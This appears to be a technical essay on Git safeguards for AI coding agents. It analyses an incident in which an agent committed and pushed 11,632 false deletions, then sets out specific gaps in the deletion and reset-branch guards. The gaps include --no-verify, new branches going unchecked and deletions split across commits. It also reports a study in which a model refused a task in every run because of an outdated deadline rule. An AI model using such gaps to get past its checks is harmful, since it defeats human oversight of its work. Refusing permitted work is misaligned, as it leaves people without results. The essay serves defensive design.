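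A push check can detect that a guard never ran by requiring proof that it did. After a successful check, the guard can store the ID of the staged contents in a place the agent can't write to, and the push check can refuse any commit without a matching record. It would then refuse commits made with a missing runner, a hook that isn't executable or `--no-verify`. The harness can also test the guard before each session by trying to commit a mass deletion in a throwaway repository. If the commit succeeds, the session shouldn't start.

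### What `git add -A` would have done

Bob names `git add -A` as the kind of command that turns false deletions into real ones, but according to the Git manual, it makes the index match the files on disk, which includes adding files that the index lacks. It would therefore have repaired the false deletions, except for any ignored files, which `git add` skips. Ignored files are unlikely to account for a whole workspace.

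`git add -u` fits better because it adds no files that the index lacks, so it would have left the false deletions in place. Staging one file by name would have left them too. No broad `git add` was necessary, since a file that the index marks as deleted is already a staged deletion, and a plain `git commit` records it. Alternatively, the files may really have been missing from disk when the agent staged its changes.

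prek's part is uncertain too. The source code of prek 0.3.9 saves unstaged changes as a patch, restores the staged version of each file, runs the hooks and reapplies the patch. It removes only placeholder entries for newly announced files from the index, which wouldn't delete thousands of existing ones. Bob doesn't give the version it used, and one of the hooks may have changed the index. But Git can get into this state. In 2019, Rajchman reported that `git stash pop --quiet`, which restores changes that somebody has set aside, marked files as deleted while they were still on disk.

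A ban on `git add -A` might therefore not have prevented the accident, but a check of the list of staged files would have, whichever command had staged them.

### The first new check

The first new check counts staged deletions before each commit, but it skips any file that is still on disk. Bob added this exception to avoid false alarms from prek. However, Git commits a staged deletion even if the file is still on disk. By Bob's account, all 11,632 files were on disk, so the check would have counted zero.

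A staged deletion is more suspicious if the file is still on disk, because the usual ways of deleting a file also remove it from disk. The main exception is `git rm --cached`, which stops tracking a file but keeps it. *File Deletion Safety Mechanism* (2026), a design for a similar guard, counts every staged deletion. It therefore also blocks someone from using `git rm --cached` to remove a large folder that should never have been in the repository, and the paper treats that block as correct.

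The design blocks commits with 200 or more deletions, while Bob's checks block those with more than 50. The accidents described so far would have fared as follows. Except in Bob's case, whether the files were still on disk is inferred from the commands involved.

| Accident | Staged deletions | Files still on disk? | Bob's first check | Count all, block above 50 | Count all, block from 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
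| Two-file commit that took in a cleanup | 32 | no | allows | allows | allows |
| Karakun, smaller repository | 151 | no | blocks | blocks | allows |
| Karakun, larger repository | 723 | no | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| spikelab's missing index | 876 | yes | allows | blocks | blocks |
| Bob's workspace | 11,632 | yes | allows | blocks | blocks |

The 200-file limit is based on estimates that normal refactoring deletes fewer than 50 files and accidents often delete more than 500. This limit would have let an agent delete every file in the smaller Karakun repository. A guard can account for a repository's size by also refusing any commit that deletes more than, say, a tenth of its files. No practical limit would catch the 32 deletions, so a guard needs a list of declared deletions to catch them.

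### The scan before a push

Bob's second check counts the files that each commit in a push deletes. It reads the commits, not the disk, so it would have stopped the 11,632 deletions before they reached the remote. It is the most useful of the three, but the published version has several gaps.

- **New branches.** When a branch doesn't exist on the remote yet, Git gives the hook an ID made of zeros. The script asks Git for all commits since that ID, Git reports an error and lists none, and the loop finishes without checking anything. The first push of every new branch therefore passes. *File Deletion Safety Mechanism* has the same loop. The script should handle this case separately, and refuse the push if Git can't produce the list.
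- **Merges.** The command that lists deletions, `git diff-tree`, prints nothing for a merge commit by default, so a badly resolved merge can drop files unnoticed.
- **Split deletions.** Ten commits that each delete 40 files pass both guards. The error message in *File Deletion Safety Mechanism* even recommends splitting the commit, and an agent may follow that advice when it should stop.
- **Moved files.** `git diff-tree` counts a moved file as a deletion by default, but the `git diff` command in Bob's first check recognizes moves. An agent that moves 60 files can therefore commit them but not push them.

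For an existing branch, also comparing the remote's current commit with the one about to replace it covers both merges and split deletions. The script can turn on rename detection for both checks to avoid the false alarm about moved files.

### The check for a reset branch

The third check is meant to prevent a repeat of the second push, in which the agent restored what Erik had removed. Each clone keeps a log of the remote branch's observed positions. Before a push, the check fetches the branch and compares the two newest entries. If the older entry isn't an ancestor of the newer, somebody has rewritten the branch, and the check blocks the push.

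Suppose X is the bad commit and Erik resets the branch to the good commit G. After the fetch, the newest entries are X and G. X isn't an ancestor of G, so the check would have stopped the second push.

Suppose a colleague then adds commit H, and the agent's clone fetches again. The newest entries are G and H, which look like an ordinary update, so the check no longer detects the reset. Git would still reject a direct push, because the agent's branch lacks H. But if the agent then runs `git pull` and merges, its branch will contain both H and X, and the push will succeed. The second check would probably catch a mass deletion at this point, but nothing would catch a faulty feature that Erik had reset the branch to remove.

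The check can also block an agent that has done everything right. Its error message includes an instruction to run `git reset --hard origin/master`. If the agent does this, then commits new work and pushes, the newest log entries are still X and G, so the check blocks the push again with the same message. Running the command again discards the new commit. This can repeat until another update reaches the clone or somebody uses the override.

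Both problems arise because the check never examines what the agent is pushing. A better version would record the first commit that the reset removed and refuse any push whose history contains it. A later update wouldn't hide the reset, and an agent that had cleaned up its branch could push immediately. Cherry-picked copies of the removed commits would still get through, because they have new IDs.

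Bob reports seven tests for the deletion guard, covering the limit, the override, boundary cases and the scan of individual commits, but doesn't mention one with files still on disk, which would have reproduced the accident. Bob also added the checks to a shared repository, so other agents using its hooks may still have the same gaps.

### How guards interfere with one another

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied a personal repository that three agent tools edited for six weeks. One of the repository's guards blocks `git reset --hard`, but Bob's third check includes an instruction for the agent to run that command. An agent with both guards would have no permitted way to continue.

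A safeguard can also disrupt the work it is meant to protect. To keep agents from editing outdated files, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set up a timer that regularly downloaded changes and temporarily set local edits aside. It kept running while agents worked. The log records 197 times it set edits aside, and some caused conflicts mid-session. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then made the timer wait while an agent was active.

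Guards on commits can also overload a build queue. Say a branch guard refuses the invoice agent's push to `main`. The agent creates `fix-dates-2`, pushes there and starts a build. If it still can't merge, it may try `fix-dates-3`, and because the task is unfinished, a scheduler may start another session that does the same. Each guard works as designed, but together they turn one blocked task into many builds, and retries at other layers can multiply them.

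A refusal therefore has to leave the task in a definite state. If the agent can fix the problem, for example by unstaging a file, the task stays open and the refusal lists what to change. If only a person can fix it, the harness marks the task as blocked, saves the work and prevents the scheduler from restarting the task. The harness should also record what a guard has refused. If the agent submits the same contents to the same destination again, the harness can return the earlier refusal, and after a second attempt it can mark the task as blocked.

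### An order for the checks

Cheap checks on the agent's machine should run first, because they can stop an error before it uses a build server or a reviewer's time. Each one also needs a rule for what happens when it can't run:

| Order | Check | If it can't run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Folder, branch and starting commit | Refuse the commit |
| 2 | Formatting and style | Continue, and let CI repeat the check |
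| 3 | Staged files and deletions | Refuse the commit |
| 4 | Secrets in the staged files | Allow the commit but refuse the push |
| 5 | Destination, deletions, secrets and removed commits in the whole push | Refuse the push |
| 6 | Review and required tests at the host | Refuse the merge |
| 7 | Limits on the job queue | Give agents a small fixed allowance |

The secret scan can fail open at the commit because the commit is still on one machine, and uncommitted work is harder to recover than committed work. It has to fail closed at the push, since somebody may copy a secret as soon as it leaves that machine. The first and third checks need only a few Git commands, so if those commands fail, something is probably wrong with the repository and committing would be unwise.

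The checks that come after formatting must run even if the formatter is missing. Bob's hook made all of its guards depend on prek, a convenience tool, so when prek was missing, the protection against mass deletion was off too.

The queue is different because blocking every job when its guard fails would stop everybody's builds. If the service that counts jobs breaks down, people's jobs can go ahead while agents are limited to, for example, one build at a time.

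### False alarms and stalled work

A false alarm that a developer could dismiss in seconds can stop an unattended agent for a whole night. Suppose an agent makes 40 legitimate commits overnight and each goes through five checks, each of which wrongly refuses 1 in 100 commits, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm before morning is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If each check wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000, the chance falls to about 18%. A false alarm does little damage if the agent can resolve it, but if only a person can, work can stop at the first commit.

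*File Deletion Safety Mechanism* sets a target of less than one false alarm a month and plans to count blocks, overrides and missed deletions. Counting overrides is useful because a guard that people override every time no longer protects anything. The design includes no results.

A guard that matches the text of a command blocks some harmless commands and misses some harmful ones. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's command guard blocked a harmless edit because a commit message quoted a forbidden command, and the same false alarm recurred weeks later. It also missed `git -C <path> reset --hard`, because its pattern required `reset` directly after `git`. In 74 recorded sessions, the guard blocked all four attempted force pushes and 13 of 19 commands that delete whole folders. The study has no count of how many blocked commands would have done harm, so these figures aren't enough to judge whether the guard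 was worth its false alarms.

Asking a person to approve everything uncertain makes review less reliable, since users who approve 93% of requests tend to stop reading them. oops-guard is meant to keep warnings rare by ignoring routine commands. Its warnings describe what a dangerous command would destroy, such as 1,204 files and three uncommitted changes. The most dangerous commands require the user to type a phrase, so pressing "y" out of habit isn't enough. These measures don't help when nobody is at the keyboard, and an agent could type the phrase itself.

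### Rules that outlast their reason

Teams usually add a rule after an accident, but nothing prompts them to remove it. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the main instruction file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. A new check then capped its size, and much of the text moved into other files. The total length of the instructions rose from 4,921 to 17,366 words within 18 days. A manual cleanup cut it by about a third, but it immediately started growing again.

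To find out which fixes still mattered, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures in isolated clones and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original tasks, three times with each fix and three times without it. The model finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, the failure didn't occur in any run, with or without the fix. In the fourth, the agent added a new skill (a file of instructions for one type of task) but left outdated skill counts in the documentation in all three runs without the fix. With the fix, an automatic check blocked the commit, and the agent corrected the counts in both runs that it finished.

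The model declined the remaining task in all six runs because the repository had a rule to put off inessential work when a deadline was close. The clones contained old deadlines, but the agents read the current date, so the deadlines looked imminent. This mismatch was a side effect of the experiment, but an outdated list of deadlines could stall an unattended agent in the same way.

The results don't justify removing a guard, even where the original failure didn't recur. One recreated case was based on an incident in which an agent ran `git reset --hard` and wiped uncommitted notes. None of the six new runs tried that command, so they never triggered the guard, and six runs are too few to rule out a recurrence. The original failures also involved other models and tools, so the difference may not be due to progress.

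Written rules are better candidates for removal than hard limits. A rule in an instruction file takes up context in every session, while a hook that never fires uses almost no resources. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model version prompted each rule and setting a date to test it again. This experiment's 30 sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so such tests are affordable. Removing a guard against losing work or leaking secrets should require much stronger evidence, because the harm from one recurrence could outweigh the effort of maintaining the guard for years.

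### The case for relying on recovery

Guards stop only the errors their designers anticipated, and Bob's new checks show how easily designers can misjudge even an error that has already happened. Recovery doesn't depend on predicting the cause, and it produces no false alarms because nobody has to undo a correct change.

Git suits this approach. Moving a branch doesn't erase the commits it used to point to, and the reflog still lists them. Willison points out that coding agents can search this log and other branches for lost code, so their users don't need to remember the commands. Bob's accident partly supports this. An agent deleted its entire workspace, and Erik got everything back by pointing the branch at an earlier commit.

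Erik could have avoided the second accident by using `git revert`. The remote branch would then have contained the bad commit followed by its reversal, and Bob's outdated copy would have been behind it. Git would have rejected any new work pushed from that copy, and merging would have kept the restored files. A revert also needs only an ordinary push, so a ban on force pushes wouldn't have stopped it. The drawback is that Git would attribute every line in the 11,632 files to the revert, making it harder to find out who originally wrote them and why.

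GitButler argues that teams should expect agents to make mistakes, and should make it fast and routine to undo them. Its advice to keep each task separate also helps with recovery, because a team that keeps unrelated changes out of its commits can undo one mistake without losing other work. Bob's commit contained a useful feature as well as the deletions, so reverting it would have removed both. GitButler sells a tool for this way of working and offers no measurements, but its reasoning is sound.

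Recovery also has to begin by stopping the agent. Erik restored the branch while Bob's schedule was still running, so the next session could have undone the repair. A safer order is to stop the sessions and the schedule, save a copy of the current state, repair the remote branch, update every clone the agents use, and only then restart the agents.

The reflog exists only in the clone where the changes happened, and by default Git removes entries for abandoned commits after 30 days. If an agent works in a temporary container, the log disappears with the container. The reflog doesn't record uncommitted edits, so a harness should save a copy of the working directory before any command that could discard them.

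### Leaked secrets

A pushed secret remains usable until its owner revokes it at the service that issued it, and many owners never do. Nearly 70% of the credentials from 2022 that GitGuardian retested still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later.

Replacing a credential is often difficult. The same key may be in a build system, several repositories and a container image, and replacing it can break anything that still uses the old one. GitGuardian examined developers' machines compromised in an attack and found each working secret in about eight places on average. Some teams leave a leaked credential in place to avoid interrupting their services.

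The 64% figure covers public leaks in general, and GitGuardian doesn't report how many involved agents. Some of the credentials may give access to little of value. But the figure is strong evidence that you can't count on somebody cleaning up after a leak, and a good reason to scan before the push.

If a secret gets through, the team should revoke it first, then replace it wherever it is in use and check the service's records for misuse. Cleaning up the Git history can wait. An agent may get the order wrong because deleting the line from the file looks like a complete fix.

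### Deployments and other outside effects

After someone reverts a faulty commit on `main`, the faulty version usually stays online until the revert has been built and deployed, which takes longer if the queue is full. The owner should therefore be able to redeploy the previous version directly, without a new build.

Reverting code also doesn't restore deleted data. If a deployment deleted a column from the customer database, reverting it brings back the code that reads the column but not the column's contents. The team has to restore a backup, which may lose every order placed since the backup was made. It is safer to deploy code that no longer uses the column, wait a few weeks, and delete the column only after somebody has confirmed that nothing needs it.

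Some jobs affect people outside the company. If an invoice agent runs the same job twice, customers may receive two bills. Undoing the commit that caused the error prevents further duplicates, but neither that nor cancelling the job takes back the second bill. The company can apologize or refund a payment, though the customer has already seen the mistake.

A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. The invoice program might hold outgoing bills for 30 minutes, during which a person or an automatic check can cancel them. The check could stop a batch if two bills have the same number or the batch total is ten times the usual amount. This works for monthly invoices, but a customer can't wait half an hour for a password reset, so checks on urgent messages have to run before the program sends them.
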